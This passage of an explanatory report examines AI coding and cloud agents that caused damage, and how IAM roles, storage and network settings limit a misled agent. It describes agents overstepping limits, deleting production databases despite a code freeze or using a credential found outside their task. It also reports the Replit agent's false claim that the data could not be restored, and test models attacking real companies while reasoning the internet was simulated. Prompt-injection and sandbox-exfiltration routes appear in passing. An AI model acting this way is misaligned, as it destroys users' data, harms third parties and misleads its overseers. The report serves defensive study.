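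Lemkin had declared a code freeze and warned the agent eleven times, in capital letters, not to change anything. Fortune (2025) reports that when Lemkin asked what had happened, the agent replied that it had run unauthorised commands and panicked when database queries came back empty. This is weak evidence of the cause, because a model can produce a plausible explanation for almost anything it has done. The agent also told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he then restored it.

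The agent could delete the live records because the app used one database for both development and production. An agent that builds an app needs permission to change and delete test data. SaaStr had assumed the test data was in a separate database, but the same permission covered the customers' records.

No technical check would have stopped a person with the same access either. The freeze existed only as text in a conversation, and SaaStr found that Replit had no way to enforce it. But a human developer who had read eleven warnings would probably have stopped, or at least asked, whereas the agent went ahead.

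Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would automatically separate development and production databases. Replit now gives each published app its own production database. It also promised a planning-only mode for the agent, though SaaStr doubted that this would enforce a freeze. The separation matters more because an agent that ignores a freeze in the development environment can destroy only test data.

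### A clean-up that deleted a course platform

On 26 February 2026, the engineer Alexey Grigorev lost the AWS infrastructure behind DataTalks.Club, an online course platform, in an accident involving Anthropic's Claude Code and the tool Terraform. *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, which he wrote as alexeyondata, gives an hour-by-hour account.

Terraform creates cloud resources from text files, a practice known as infrastructure as code. It also keeps a state file, which lists the resources it has created and now manages. A command to destroy everything deletes only the resources listed in that file.

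Grigorev wanted to move a second website to AWS. Claude advised him to keep it separate from the course platform, but he put both under one Terraform set-up to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. The accident then happened in four steps:

1. Grigorev had changed computers and left the state file on the old one. Terraform therefore found no existing resources and began to create everything again. He noticed and stopped it, but it had already made some duplicates.
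2. He asked Claude to find the duplicates and delete them one by one with AWS's command-line tool.
3. Meanwhile he copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer so that Claude could compare the two sets of resources. Claude unpacked it and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the whole course platform. Grigorev didn't notice.
4. Claude announced that destroying the resources through Terraform would be cleaner than deleting them singly. This sounded reasonable to Grigorev, who let it continue.

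Terraform deleted the database, the network, the servers and the load balancers. It also deleted the automatic database snapshots that Grigorev relied on as backups. He paid for a higher level of AWS support, which adds about 10% to his bill, and AWS found a snapshot that he could not see in his own account. AWS restored it about 24 hours after the deletion. One table held 1,943,200 rows, from two and a half years of courses.

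Fortune (2026) attributes the deletion to a small set-up mistake on a new laptop. The mistake started the incident, but the duplicates it created did not harm the platform. The incident became a disaster because the login Claude was using had permission to delete the production database and its snapshots, and nobody had switched on AWS's deletion protection.

When a person runs the same command by hand, Terraform normally lists what it is about to destroy and waits for them to type "yes". According to Grigorev's timeline, the command ran with automatic approval, which skips that confirmation. Someone reading the list would have had a good chance of noticing a database among the duplicates, though a tired person at eleven at night might have missed it.

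Grigorev blames himself for delegating this step. He now reads every plan and runs the commands himself. He has also turned on deletion protection, set up backups that Terraform does not manage, and moved the state file to S3 so it no longer depends on one laptop.

### A token for changing domain names

PocketOS makes software for car rental companies and kept its database with the hosting company Railway. On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the database in nine seconds, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, said its customers lost reservations and some could not find records for people who had come to collect a car.

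Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything. In Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that the agent took deletion to be a reasonable step towards fixing an unrelated problem. It searched the computer for a credential and found a Railway access token in a file unrelated to its task.

The Daily WTF quotes Crane as saying that PocketOS had created this token only to add and remove domain names. He said he would never have stored it had he known it could also delete databases. Railway offers tokens limited to a single part of one project, but this one covered the entire account. Abdelwahab concedes that the token creation process didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest path gave more access than the work required.

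A database deleted in Railway's web dashboard stayed recoverable for 48 hours, but a deletion through the API took effect immediately, whether a person, a script or an agent requested it. Agents tend to use the API, which lacked this protection.

Railway restored the data from disaster backups stored elsewhere. It has since extended the 48-hour delay to deletions through the API. An agent whose token has excessive permissions can still delete a database, but the database's owner has time to undo the deletion.

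### A role that was broader than expected

In December 2025, an AWS cost-reporting service for customers failed in one region. The Financial Times, citing four Amazon employees, reported that engineers had let Kiro, AWS's coding agent, make changes in production. Kiro had decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working on, according to CRN's summary of the report, *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*.

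Amazon rejected this explanation. It attributed the failure to a misconfigured role and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. An AWS spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer's role had "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default. A senior Amazon employee had told the Financial Times that the engineers let the agent resolve the problem without intervening, and called the result "entirely foreseeable".

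These accounts agree more than the argument suggests, since the role permitted the change and the agent may well have chosen it. According to The Decoder, Amazon also told reporters that the involvement of AI tools was a coincidence and that it had seen no evidence of more mistakes with such tools. But Amazon has not published a comparison of error rates with and without agents, so its statement offers little reassurance.

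In response, Amazon introduced mandatory peer review for access to production, so until then an engineer with this role could apparently have made the same change alone.

### The agent that spent $50,000

An agent can also do harm by repeating an action it is allowed to take. Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* describes a case from a 2026 report by Mandiant, Google's security consultancy. A company's accounting agent got into a loop and made more than 15,000 API calls in less than an hour. The calls cost about $50,000, or roughly $3 each, and disrupted ongoing business transactions.

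The agent presumably needed its permission to call the API, so a least-privilege policy would not have helped. IAM checks whether each call is allowed but doesn't count calls, so only a separate limit on calls or spending could have stopped the loop. A person could not have made four calls a second by hand and would have noticed the repetition long before the thousandth call.

Spending alerts are too slow to stop such a loop. AWS's audit log records model calls and server starts within minutes, but their cost appears in the billing data about a day later (InfoQ, 2026). An alert on the bill would have reached the company many hours after the money was spent, whereas an alert on the number of calls might have allowed the company to stop the loop partway.

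### What an ordinary program would have done

The verdicts used for attacks also work for accidents, if one asks whether a competently written program could have caused the same one.

| Case | Permission that made it possible | Check on a person with the same permission | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Write access to one database for testing and live data | None, only the instruction not to make changes | Amplified |
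| DataTalks.Club, February 2026 | A login that could delete the database and its snapshots | Terraform's list and confirmation, unless the person skipped them | Amplified |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | A token for the whole Railway account | A 48-hour delay in the dashboard, none through the API | Amplified |
| AWS, December 2025 | A role broader than expected | Apparently none until Amazon required peer review | Inherited on Amazon's account, amplified on the newspaper's |
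| Accounting agent, 2026 | Costly API calls without an effective limit | None needed, since nobody could call so fast by hand | Inherited if the program had a bug, amplified if the model kept choosing to call |

The agent's contribution is clearest in the PocketOS case. A script for changing domain names would have used the token for years without its excess permission causing harm. The agent searched for a credential that wasn't part of its task and used it for something other than changing domain names. At DataTalks.Club, a clean-up script would have failed to delete a duplicate and stopped with an error. Claude switched to a different method, which is often what makes an agent useful.

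People deleted production databases by accident long before agents existed, and the broad logins and missing backups in these cases would have been dangerous with a careless engineer too. An agent acts faster, may try another way when its first attempt fails, and often works without the confirmation prompts and delays that designers built for people.

### Tests that were connected to the internet

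Network settings determine which other computers an agent can reach. If the settings are wrong, the agent can harm strangers, whose systems may have nothing to do with the account.

In 2026, a misconfiguration gave Anthropic's models internet access during tests that Anthropic was running on them, although the prompts stated that they had none. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to break into a target machine and find a piece of secret text, and an outside partner had built the environments. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three break-ins in July, and Anthropic's alignment assessment of September 2026 added a fourth.

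| Model | What it did |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public source of Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records |
| An internal research model | Broke into accounts belonging to third parties, then stopped when it concluded that they were real |
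| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third parties' systems after it had tried and failed to abort its task |

Anthropic treats the misconfiguration and the models' conduct as separate faults. It believes none of the incidents would have occurred if the environments had been isolated as intended. But the open connection didn't force any model to attack anyone, and Anthropic believes its models should behave properly even when other protections fail.

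In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models' written reasoning repeatedly called the internet a simulation. By September, it had concluded that it had relied too heavily on that reasoning. It now describes two forms of misaligned behaviour: biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and recklessness, in which they kept pursuing the task when this could cause harm.

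Some of the evidence for this comes from experiments in which Anthropic restarted a model partway through the original record and changed what it saw. When Anthropic made it clearer to Mythos 5 that the systems were real, the model acknowledged the possible harm more often but mostly kept attacking. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company and assumed that the company was part of the exercise. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. The research model had originally stopped by itself, but it continued in most reruns, so it may have stopped by chance.

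Newer models did better in a simulated version of the exercise. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so the lower figure may not carry over to real systems.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. The institute had deliberately given it internet access, so a wrong setting was not the cause. In July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment, so even a network designed to be closed can fail to contain a model. Meta and Google have also confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during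 tests (CNN, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, August 2026; The Indian Express, *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*, September 2026).

Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs the model to attack and the usual safeguards are on. It found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done. It also searched about 481 million records of its models' work and found no other case as severe. This is some reassurance, though its first, smaller search had missed the Opus 4.6 incident.

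The open connection is an amplified weakness. An ordinary testing program attacks the addresses on its list, so an accidental route to the internet would usually have no effect. If the name of a fictional target led to a real company, such a program might have attacked that company too, much as Opus 4.7 did, but it would not have registered an email account and published software to reach its goal. The prompt's statement that there was no internet access, like Lemkin's freeze, described a limit that no setting enforced.

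### Models that write and repair infrastructure code

Agents also create settings that later programs inherit. Developers ask models to write infrastructure code, and a mistake in one file can reappear in every account where a company uses that file.

*Can Developers rely on LLMs for Secure IaC Development?* (Firouzi, Bhatt and Ghafari, 2026) tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash on 89 tasks and checked the resulting code for known weaknesses, such as passwords written into the code or administrator rights by default. Only 7% of the scripts were fully secure. Three quarters of GPT-4o's scripts and 56% of Gemini's contained a weakness that the model did not warn about. When the researchers asked for secure code, the secure share rose to 17% for GPT-4o and barely changed for Gemini, at 8%.

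Firouzi and colleagues made the tasks deliberately difficult by basing them on insecure patterns that people had published on GitHub. A task might ask outright for an outdated method of protecting passwords. The 7% therefore measures how often the models resisted or corrected a bad request, and they should do better on ordinary requests. The study didn't compare the models with human developers, and both models are old. It also covered Ansible and Puppet, which mostly configure servers, so it doesn't show how often a model would write a role with wildcard storage permissions.

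Repair is a different task, because the model starts from a fault that somebody has already found. Chauhan (2026), in *IaC-Guard-V*, took 70 faulty files, 50 for Terraform and 20 for Kubernetes, from the test collection of a scanner called Checkov. Such scanners compare code with a list of rules. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick repaired each file, and a repair counted as successful only if it met three conditions:

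- Checkov could still read the file.
- The original fault no longer appeared in Checkov's results.
- No new fault appeared.

Every repair met the first condition, but only 32% to 50% met all three when the model had a single attempt. In one file with an unencrypted disk, Sonnet 4.6 removed the server's public internet address instead of encrypting the disk. This looks like a sensible security improvement, so a reviewer might have approved it and left the disk unencrypted. The change might also have made the server unreachable for people who needed it.

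The instructions may have caused some of these failures. In the simplest version of the test, the model was told only that the file contained a security fault, so it could have fixed a real weakness that Checkov didn't test for. Yet models that received the exact rule and the affected lines did worse on Terraform files, perhaps because they also had to answer in a rigid format.

When Chauhan passed Checkov's results back to the model and allowed two more attempts, the success rate rose to between 68% and 92%. Llama with this feedback did better than the strongest commercial model without it, at one-twelfth of the cost per successful repair. But Checkov both supplied the feedback and judged the results, so the higher figures show that the models learned to pass its checks. Chauhan did not deploy the repaired files to see whether the infrastructure still worked.

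Models are better at finding faults than these results might suggest. In a master's thesis from the University of Turku, *A Comparative Study of Rule-Based and LLM-Based IaC Security Misconfiguration Detection*, Bin Bari (2026) compared four models with established scanners on Terraform code for AWS. Sonnet 4.6 correctly identified 82 misconfigurations and the scanner tfsec found 79. The difference is too small to rank them, but the result shows that a model can match a scanner. The models were better than the scanners at spotting problems that depend on context, such as a test-environment setting that had ended up in production. Giving the models examples sometimes produced more false alarms.

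Older models were also better at finding weaknesses than at writing secure code. With step-by-step instructions, the two models in Firouzi and colleagues' study detected at least 67% of the weaknesses in real scripts from GitHub, but they rarely wrote secure scripts themselves. Developers can therefore have a model or a scanner check code that another model wrote, which is roughly what Chauhan's feedback did.

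Checking code can't catch every problem that arises when an agent applies it. Some scanners would have warned Grigorev that his database lacked deletion protection, but none could have found the wrong state file by reading the code, because the error was elsewhere.

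## Are these faults of the cloud provider or of the customer?

Alexey Grigorev blamed himself when Claude deleted his course platform, and the login with broad permissions and the missing deletion protection were his own settings. PocketOS's founder had more reason to complain, because Railway's token could do more than he knew, and Railway later changed its service. Most of the weaknesses researchers reported in AWS and Google Cloud fall between these two cases, because the provider set the default and the customer kept it.

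### How providers divide the work

Cloud companies split security duties with their customers, an arrangement called shared responsibility. According to AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model*, AWS handles security "of" the cloud, meaning the buildings, hardware, networks and software that run its services. Customers handle security "in" the cloud, which covers what they put there and how they set it up.

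The division of responsibility depends on the service. A customer who rents a virtual machine has to update its operating system and configure its firewall. With S3, AWS runs the machines and the operating system, and the customer manages the data, chooses the encryption options and sets permissions through IAM. Customers are responsible for less as AWS manages more, but they are always responsible for permissions.

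AI services follow the same pattern. For AWS Security Agent, AWS takes responsibility for the infrastructure, the AI models and the agents that test customers' systems for weaknesses. If the shop builds its own agent on AgentCore, it is responsible for the agent's instructions, tools and roles.

This makes the shop's attachment function an easy case, because the shop's developer chose the storage wildcard. Blame is harder to assign when a provider's tool writes a role's policy and places it in the customer's account. The customer owns the role and can edit it, so it is formally the customer's responsibility. That determines who has to correct the policy, but not whether the provider should have written a better one.

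The training company KodeKloud cites a Gartner projection that 99% of cloud security failures through 2025 would be the customer's fault. This was a forecast, and any such count depends on whether defaults are classified as the provider's responsibility or the customer's. For example, a breach through a role that AWS's toolkit had generated would probably count as a customer failure.

### What the providers replied

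AWS's strongest case that the customer was at fault is the intrusion that Brucato and Clark reconstructed for Sysdig. Hackread's *Exposed AWS Credentials Lead to AI-Assisted Cloud Breach in 8 Minutes* quotes AWS as saying that its services "operated as designed" and that misconfigured S3 buckets had let the attacker in. In the same statement, reported in HotHardware's *AWS Cloud Breach Achieved Admin Access In Record Time*, AWS advised customers never to open storage to the public and to follow least privilege. The facts support AWS, because buckets are private unless someone opens them, and the customer had also stored permanent keys in them and given a function administrator rights.

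The AgentCore starter toolkit is different because AWS wrote the role. Unit 42 reported the problem on 17 November 2025, and AWS sent its clarifications on 28 January 2026. AWS agreed that the generated roles did not follow least privilege and said nobody should use them in production. It added a warning to the documentation that the roles were meant for development and testing, but in June 2026 it was still advertising automatic role creation in the toolkit's guide as "Instant Setup".

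Google responded similarly to Unit 42's Vertex AI findings. It revised its documentation to explain which accounts and agents Vertex AI uses, and recommended that customers replace the default service agent with their own service account, with only the permissions the agent needs. Google told Shparaga and Hasson, who reported two other routes to Vertex AI's service agents, that the services worked as intended.

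Shah, who works at Amazon but did the study independently, reported to Google's reward programme that Model Armor had missed every planted log entry. Google answered that bypasses of safety guardrails were out of scope, "regardless of how serious, creative, or easy the exploit is". Shah also reported Prompt Shield's misses to Microsoft, but the paper records no reply.

Google has a reasonable argument for this exclusion. A filter that estimates whether text is malicious will always miss some wording, so researchers could submit new examples forever. Google may also improve the filter without offering rewards for these reports. Still, companies buy such filters to catch injected instructions, and a customer would want to know how often one misses them in logs.

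AWS also advises against depending on filters of this kind. *Four security principles for agentic AI systems* summarises the company's answer to a January 2026 request for information from NIST, the US standards agency. AWS argues that a language model can't enforce security rules reliably, so organisations should put fixed controls outside the agent. Those controls include the agent's permissions, so by this argument the provider's default roles matter more.

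### What the researchers object to

Researchers' main objection is that customers keep the defaults. Tenable's figures on SageMaker notebooks and Datadog's on Azure access keys show that defaults persist, but they are only indirect evidence that warnings fail, because they don't compare customers' behaviour before and after a warning. Warnings might fail because a developer who can deploy an agent with a single command has little reason to read the documentation on permissions.

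Customers also can't change some defaults. Unit 42 calls the fixed scopes on Vertex AI's access tokens a structural weakness, even though IAM blocked access to email and documents by default. It adds that the security implications of a behaviour may not be obvious even when the provider documents it.

Providers can reply that they don't know what a customer's program will need. If the default role is too narrow, the program fails on its first run, and a frustrated developer may give it administrator rights. This is a good defense of broad default roles for arbitrary code, but a weaker one for the AgentCore toolkit. The toolkit created the agent's memory store and image repository, so its policy could have named them instead of using wildcards. AWS also had many chances to distribute a narrower policy. releasealert.dev's *aws/bedrock-agentcore-starter-toolkit* lists 54 releases, on average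 one every five or six days.

Amazon's own experience suggests that customers will struggle to check their roles. When its cost-reporting service failed in December 2025, Amazon blamed an engineer's role that had broader permissions than expected. If such a role can go unnoticed at the company that runs AWS, the shop's developer can miss one too.

### Which findings providers treated as flaws

Providers did fix many of the weaknesses that researchers reported. The table compares what an attacker needed with what the provider did.

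| Finding | What the attacker needed | Response |
|---|---|---|
| AgentCore toolkit did not check who owned a bucket | A bucket name registered in advance | AWS issued a security bulletin and fixed it |
| AgentCore toolkit generated account-wide roles | Control of one agent | AWS added a warning |
| SageMaker and other services had broad default roles | A malicious model that a user imported | AWS narrowed the defaults |
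| AgentCore's metadata service answered without a token | A way to forge requests from an agent | AWS required the token for new agents |
| Amazon Q ran some commands without asking | A file that the assistant read | AWS added a confirmation |
| Gemini Cloud Assist followed text in logs | A web request | Google fixed it |
| Cloud Composer ran installations under a broad account | A login that could edit a Composer environment | Google changed the account |
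| Vertex AI agents ran under a broad service agent | A malicious agent deployed in the project | Google revised its documentation |
| Ray on Vertex AI gave viewers administrator rights on a machine | A login with the Viewer role | Google said it worked as intended |
| Model Armor missed instructions in logs | Text in a log | Google said it was out of scope |

Providers were most willing to fix a flaw when an outsider with no rights in the account could exploit a mistake in the provider's own software. When an attacker already had a foothold and used permissions that the role had, providers tended to document the weakness instead of fixing it. IAM had checked each request correctly, so providers considered the service to be working as designed, although the design itself can grant too much access.

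AWS applied both approaches to the same toolkit. It gave the missing ownership check a vulnerability number and a patch, and it issued a warning about the broad role. Yet an outsider who exploited the missing check could have used the role to reach every other AgentCore agent in the account. *AWS Bedrock 'Agent God Mode'*, by the identity product vendor SecureW2, describes the role as a failure of authorization design and not "a single patchable bug". That explains why the role didn't fit AWS's usual process for vulnerabilities, but AWS could still have changed the policy.

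AWS had done so a year earlier, when it narrowed the default roles that Aqua Security had reported. Besides SageMaker and Glue, Aqua's report covered EMR, which processes large datasets, and Lightsail, a simplified hosting service, according to The Hacker News' *AWS Default IAM Roles* (2025). AWS also updated its documentation, as SecurityBuzz's *AWS Defaults Could Lead to Service Takeover* reports. AWS may have treated the AgentCore role differently because it regards the toolkit as a prototyping tool, while many customers use SageMaker's default roles for real work.

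Google's decisions are also hard to reconcile. In both Composer and Ray, someone with a limited login could get the credentials of a much more powerful account, but Google changed only Composer. Severity might explain the difference, since the Composer flaw could give an attacker control of far more of the project, while the scopes on Ray's token limited what an attacker could do.

When AWS changed a default, it usually did so only for new resources, as with SageMaker's roles and AgentCore's metadata service. This avoids breaking programs that depend on the old behaviour, but customers who already had the problem must fix it themselves.

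### Whether the defaults are safer now

By December 2026, AWS had replaced the starter toolkit with a newer command-line tool for new projects. In June, AWS's documentation still warned that the new tool's policies gave broad access and were unsuitable for production (AWS). It now says that no single least-privilege policy fits every project, and tells customers to use broad deployment permissions only for development and testing and to write their own policies for production (AWS). These instructions cover the permissions of whoever deploys the agent, but the sample role for the agent itself is still broader than an agent needs.

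The role manager feature that AWS released in August 2026 moved some defaults in the opposite direction. For a well-defined task, such as sending an event to a message queue, it grants only the permissions the task needs. But when a customer creates a Lambda function, AWS can't predict what the code will do, so role manager attaches the PowerUserAccess policy (AWS). This gives the function access to AWS services across the account, though not to IAM, the organisation's structure or the account settings.

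If the shop's developer had created the attachment function this way, its role would have been even broader than the storage wildcard, with access to databases and servers too. The function could also have replaced the code of other Lambda functions, which is how the attacker in the Sysdig case became an administrator. The restriction on managing IAM would not have prevented this, because the new code would run under the other function's role.

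In its guide to narrowing these roles, AWS calls most of them "over-permissive by default" and explains that they help people get started without IAM getting in the way. It recommends inspecting any template that grants broad access before relying on it (AWS). It also recommends turning role manager off and narrowing its roles before an application goes into production. CloudTrail records each role that role manager creates, and an organisation's administrators can block the feature in all their accounts.

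For most accounts, role manager is off unless someone enables it. Customers who get it through the new sign-up process can't turn it off until they activate advanced features, according to AWS's *Create roles automatically with role manager*. They are also likely to have the least experience with IAM. Turning it off doesn't change existing roles, so a customer still has to narrow each role's permissions. AWS offers these customers 90 days of free analysis to find unused permissions, but this helps only if they know to look.

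Google has kept the broad service agent as the default for Vertex AI agents, although customers can choose a narrower identity. There is less evidence about Microsoft, but Datadog's 2026 report found that Microsoft's AI resources still came with long-lived keys already generated.

### What official guidance expects

Six government cyber security agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States published joint guidance, *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (NCSC-NZ, 2026), on 1 May. It advises organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and to use agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive information. Many companies already use agents well beyond these limits, and the shop would too, because its assistant handles customers' personal details.

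The agencies address developers, vendors and operators instead of dividing duties between a cloud provider and its customer. In the version published by ASD's ACSC, Australia's cyber security centre, the design advice is mainly for developers, who should give each agent its own identity and only the permissions its approved tasks need. The advice on deployment and operation is for both vendors and operators. It includes setting systems to stop and ask a person when they are uncertain, limiting agents' privileges and monitoring changes to them.

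AWS fits two of these descriptions, as the developer of the toolkit and the vendor of AgentCore. The shop both develops and operates its assistant. Both companies therefore have a duty under the guidance to apply least privilege, and neither can rely on the other to do it. However, the guidance doesn't tell vendors to ship narrow IAM roles. Its advice on secure defaults mostly concerns what an agent should do when something goes wrong, though the appendix briefly mentions "safe defaults". The document is advisory and sets no penalty for providers that ignore it.

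AWS takes a similar position on least privilege in its response to NIST, where it considers the principle at least as important for agents as for traditional systems. AWS also says customers should expand an agent's autonomy gradually as it proves reliable. A default role with access to almost every service reverses this order, because the customer starts with broad permissions and has to remember to remove them.

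AWS also warns against asking people to approve every action an agent takes, because they will start approving by reflex and liability will shift to "humans who have been placed in a position to fail". Researchers could make the same criticism of a broad role that comes with a warning. AWS can reasonably answer that editing a role once is easier than judging hundreds of requests, but someone still has to know that editing it is their job. The agencies tell organisations to assign responsibility for an agent's errors clearly and to record who owns the risk. In the shop, that would mean naming the person who checks the attachment function's role before customers start sending tickets.

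## How should roles, storage and networks be set so that a misled agent can do little?

The person responsible for the attachment function's role at the shop can remove most of the danger by editing one policy. IAM rejects any request the role doesn't permit, no matter how well an attacker worded the ticket or which model read it. Settings for credentials, buckets and network connections work the same way. Each would have stopped some, but not all, of the known attacks and accidents.

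### One role for each agent and tool

When several agents or functions share a role, an attacker who misleads one of them can use every permission that any of them needs. AWS advises developers to start each agent's role with no permissions and add only what its tasks require. A Lambda function that serves as a tool runs under its own role, which should be limited in the same way.

On Vertex AI, Unit 42's malicious agent could read every bucket in the project. With a dedicated service account, which Google now recommends, the agent could still have leaked its token, but the token would have given access to few buckets or none.

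Separate roles achieve little if their policies use wildcards. Unit 42 found that the roles AWS's starter toolkit generated covered the whole account, so an attacker who controlled one agent could read every other agent's memory. If the policy had named one memory store and one image repository, the attacker would have got only that agent's conversations and code. IAM policies can also name specific guardrails, and Parizer and Peleg recommend enforcing these in production so that nobody can substitute a weaker one from a development account.

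Limiting a role to a named resource protects other resources but not the named one. It would not have protected Jason Lemkin's records at Replit, because the test data and the live data were in the same database. It also would not have stopped the accounting agent that spent $50,000 on an API it presumably needed.

### Limits that override a role's own policy

People make mistakes in policies, so AWS also offers outer limits. A permission boundary is a second policy on a role that sets the most the role can ever do. It grants nothing by itself. AWS recommends one for every agent's role, because the ceiling holds even if somebody later widens the role's ordinary policy. A session policy sets a similar ceiling for one set of temporary credentials, and an explicit deny overrides any permission. For a role, these combine as follows:

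allowed requests = (role policy ∩ permission boundary ∩ session policy) − explicit denies

A request must be in all three sets and must not match a deny. Policies on buckets and other resources can also grant access, so an administrator has to check those separately. An organisation can also limit all its accounts at once with what AWS calls service control policies.

In the intrusion Sysdig investigated, a boundary that excluded IAM actions would have stopped the altered function from creating access keys for other users. But a boundary limits only the identity it is attached to. The shop's contractor could pass the accounting role to a new code interpreter, and would still have got the invoices unless the contractor's own boundary excluded the permission to pass that role.

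Explicit denies suit secrets well, because few programs need any particular secret. In Parizer and Peleg's SharePoint case, the intruder could look for any role in the account with permission to read the knowledge base's login. They advise putting a deny in the secret's own policy. If the deny covers every identity except the knowledge base's role, roles with access to "every secret" lose access to this one without anyone having to find and fix them first. The deny would not stop an intruder who controls the knowledge base's role or can edit the secret's policy, and it would not reduce the permissions of the SharePoint application behind the login.

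### Credentials that expire and match the user

A program can request temporary credentials with fewer permissions than its role by attaching a session policy for the task. AWS recommends that these credentials last 15 to 60 minutes. AWS puts broad limits on the role, operation-specific limits on the session, and user-specific limits on the token that identifies the user.

Expiry helps when somebody finds a credential later. The keys in the Sysdig case were permanent, and PocketOS's agent found its Railway token in an unrelated file. Both would probably have been useless if they had expired after an hour. Expiry helps much less when someone uses a credential at once. The Sysdig attacker gained administrator rights within ten minutes and Torkura's attack on AgentCore took under a minute, so even a 15-minute credential would have lasted long enough. Limiting a credential's permissions therefore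 matters more than shortening its lifetime.

Limiting an agent's credentials to its user's rights stops the user from getting anything through the agent that they couldn't open directly, but it doesn't help when the user has broad rights. Alexey Grigorev had permission to destroy his course platform, so an agent with his rights did too. When the user is an administrator, the agent's session has to be limited to the permissions its task needs. AWS suggests granting elevated permissions only when an operation needs them and withdrawing them automatically afterwards.

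Policies can also require that requests come from the company's private network, so that stolen credentials fail on the thief's computer. The credentials still work for someone who runs commands on the agent's own machine, which BeyondTrust showed a caller could do.

### Separate roles for deploying and running

Deploying an agent involves creating resources, replacing code and passing roles, but a running agent seldom needs to do any of this. According to AWS, the starter toolkit already uses two roles, one that runs the agent and one that builds its container image. If Parizer and Peleg's medical company had kept deployment permissions on a separate role, the forged request to its tool server would have given the attacker only the access the server needed to handle surveys.

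The separation does not protect against an attacker who starts on the deployment side. Shparaga and Hasson needed only a login that could update an agent on Vertex AI. In Cloud Composer, the problem was the build's separate account.

### Who can read and write the storage

Block Public Access would have kept the Sysdig attacker from reading the keys, and it would override the shop's mistaken policy that let anyone upload manuals. It doesn't limit roles inside the account, and it has no effect on a bucket that belongs to someone else, such as the one an attacker could have used to tamper with the starter toolkit's builds.

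A bucket that feeds a knowledge base needs limits on who can write to it, as well as on public access. The shop should let one role publish to the documents bucket and deny write access to everyone else, including functions with wildcard storage permissions. Suppliers can upload manuals to a different bucket, and an employee can read them before copying them over. An attacker could not then plant a false page of return rules or edit the access list that AWS keeps in the documents bucket.

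This control fails if the knowledge base also reads product reviews or a wiki that many people edit. It can't work for logs, because a web server has to record what strangers send. It also wouldn't keep the managers' memo from customers, since the person who uploaded it was allowed to. The memo needs a permission check during the search or, more simply, a knowledge base that the support assistant can't query.

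### Metadata services and outbound traffic

Configuring the metadata service to require a session token blocks most forged requests, such as one sent through a flawed tool server. This doesn't stop code already running inside the machine, so the safest code interpreter has no role. A program outside the interpreter can copy in the files a calculation needs. Running interpreters without a role would have closed the route Sonrai Security found through them, but not the one through AgentCore's runtime, which always has a role.

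Limits on outbound traffic restrict where data can go. They would have prevented Anthropic's test incidents by keeping the models from reaching strangers' systems. They also help against malicious software that an agent installs. Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026) describes an intruder who hijacked a software company developer's session with an AI coding assistant. The assistant recommended a poisoned package. Once it was installed, the intruder stole access tokens and released a worm that spread through about 100 of the company's code repositories. Mandiant advises companies to check recommended packages against an approved list and to fetch all packages through an internal repository.

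A company that limits web traffic also has to filter domain name look-ups, which Unit 42 used to smuggle data out of AgentCore's sandbox. AWS's *Deployment roles*, a set of sample policies for an agent project, includes permissions for a firewall on these look-ups. Outbound limits would not have protected the shop's invoices, because the attacker is a customer and receives the stolen file in the assistant's ordinary reply.

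### The support assistant's policy, before and after

The shop's developer can now change the attachment function so that the model chooses only the file name and whether to save or fetch the file. The code sets the bucket. The web form's program supplies the ticket number, which the model can't change, and the function requests temporary credentials for that ticket's folder.

| Part | Before | After |
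|---|---|---|
| Attachment function | Every storage action on every bucket | Read and write files in the attachments bucket, one ticket's folder at a time |
| Agent | Read any ticket, query the knowledge base, call the function and the model, write logs | No access to stored tickets, because the web form passes on the current one; the other permissions each name one resource |
| Knowledge base | List and read the documents bucket | The same |
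| Documents bucket | Any role with a storage wildcard can write to it | Only the publishing role can write to it |
| Invoices and backups | Any role with a storage wildcard can read or delete them | A deny covers every role except those of the accounting and backup programs |

S3 has 106 actions and the account has four buckets, so the old policy allowed up to 424 combinations of an action and a bucket. The true figure is a little lower because some actions apply to the whole account. The new policy allows two. It closely resembles the example in AWS's guidance on credentials, which lets a role read and write objects in one bucket. A ticket can now affect only the attachments bucket, and can draw on the documents through the search.

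Yeboah-Duako and Datta use a similar count for their task list application. Its five functions have six permissions each, for a total of 30 grants, but need only five. Giving each function a separate policy therefore cuts the total by 83.3%. The shop's reduction is larger because the shop started with a wildcard.

The drawback of the new set-up is that the assistant can't see the photograph from an old ticket, so a customer who opens another ticket a month later has to send it again. Some shops would accept a folder for each customer instead, but they would first need a reliable way to identify each customer.

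### What a successful injection can still do

Suppose a ticket misleads the model completely. With the new policies, it can still make the assistant do the following:

- Read or overwrite the files attached to that ticket.
- Save a harmful file that an employee may later open.
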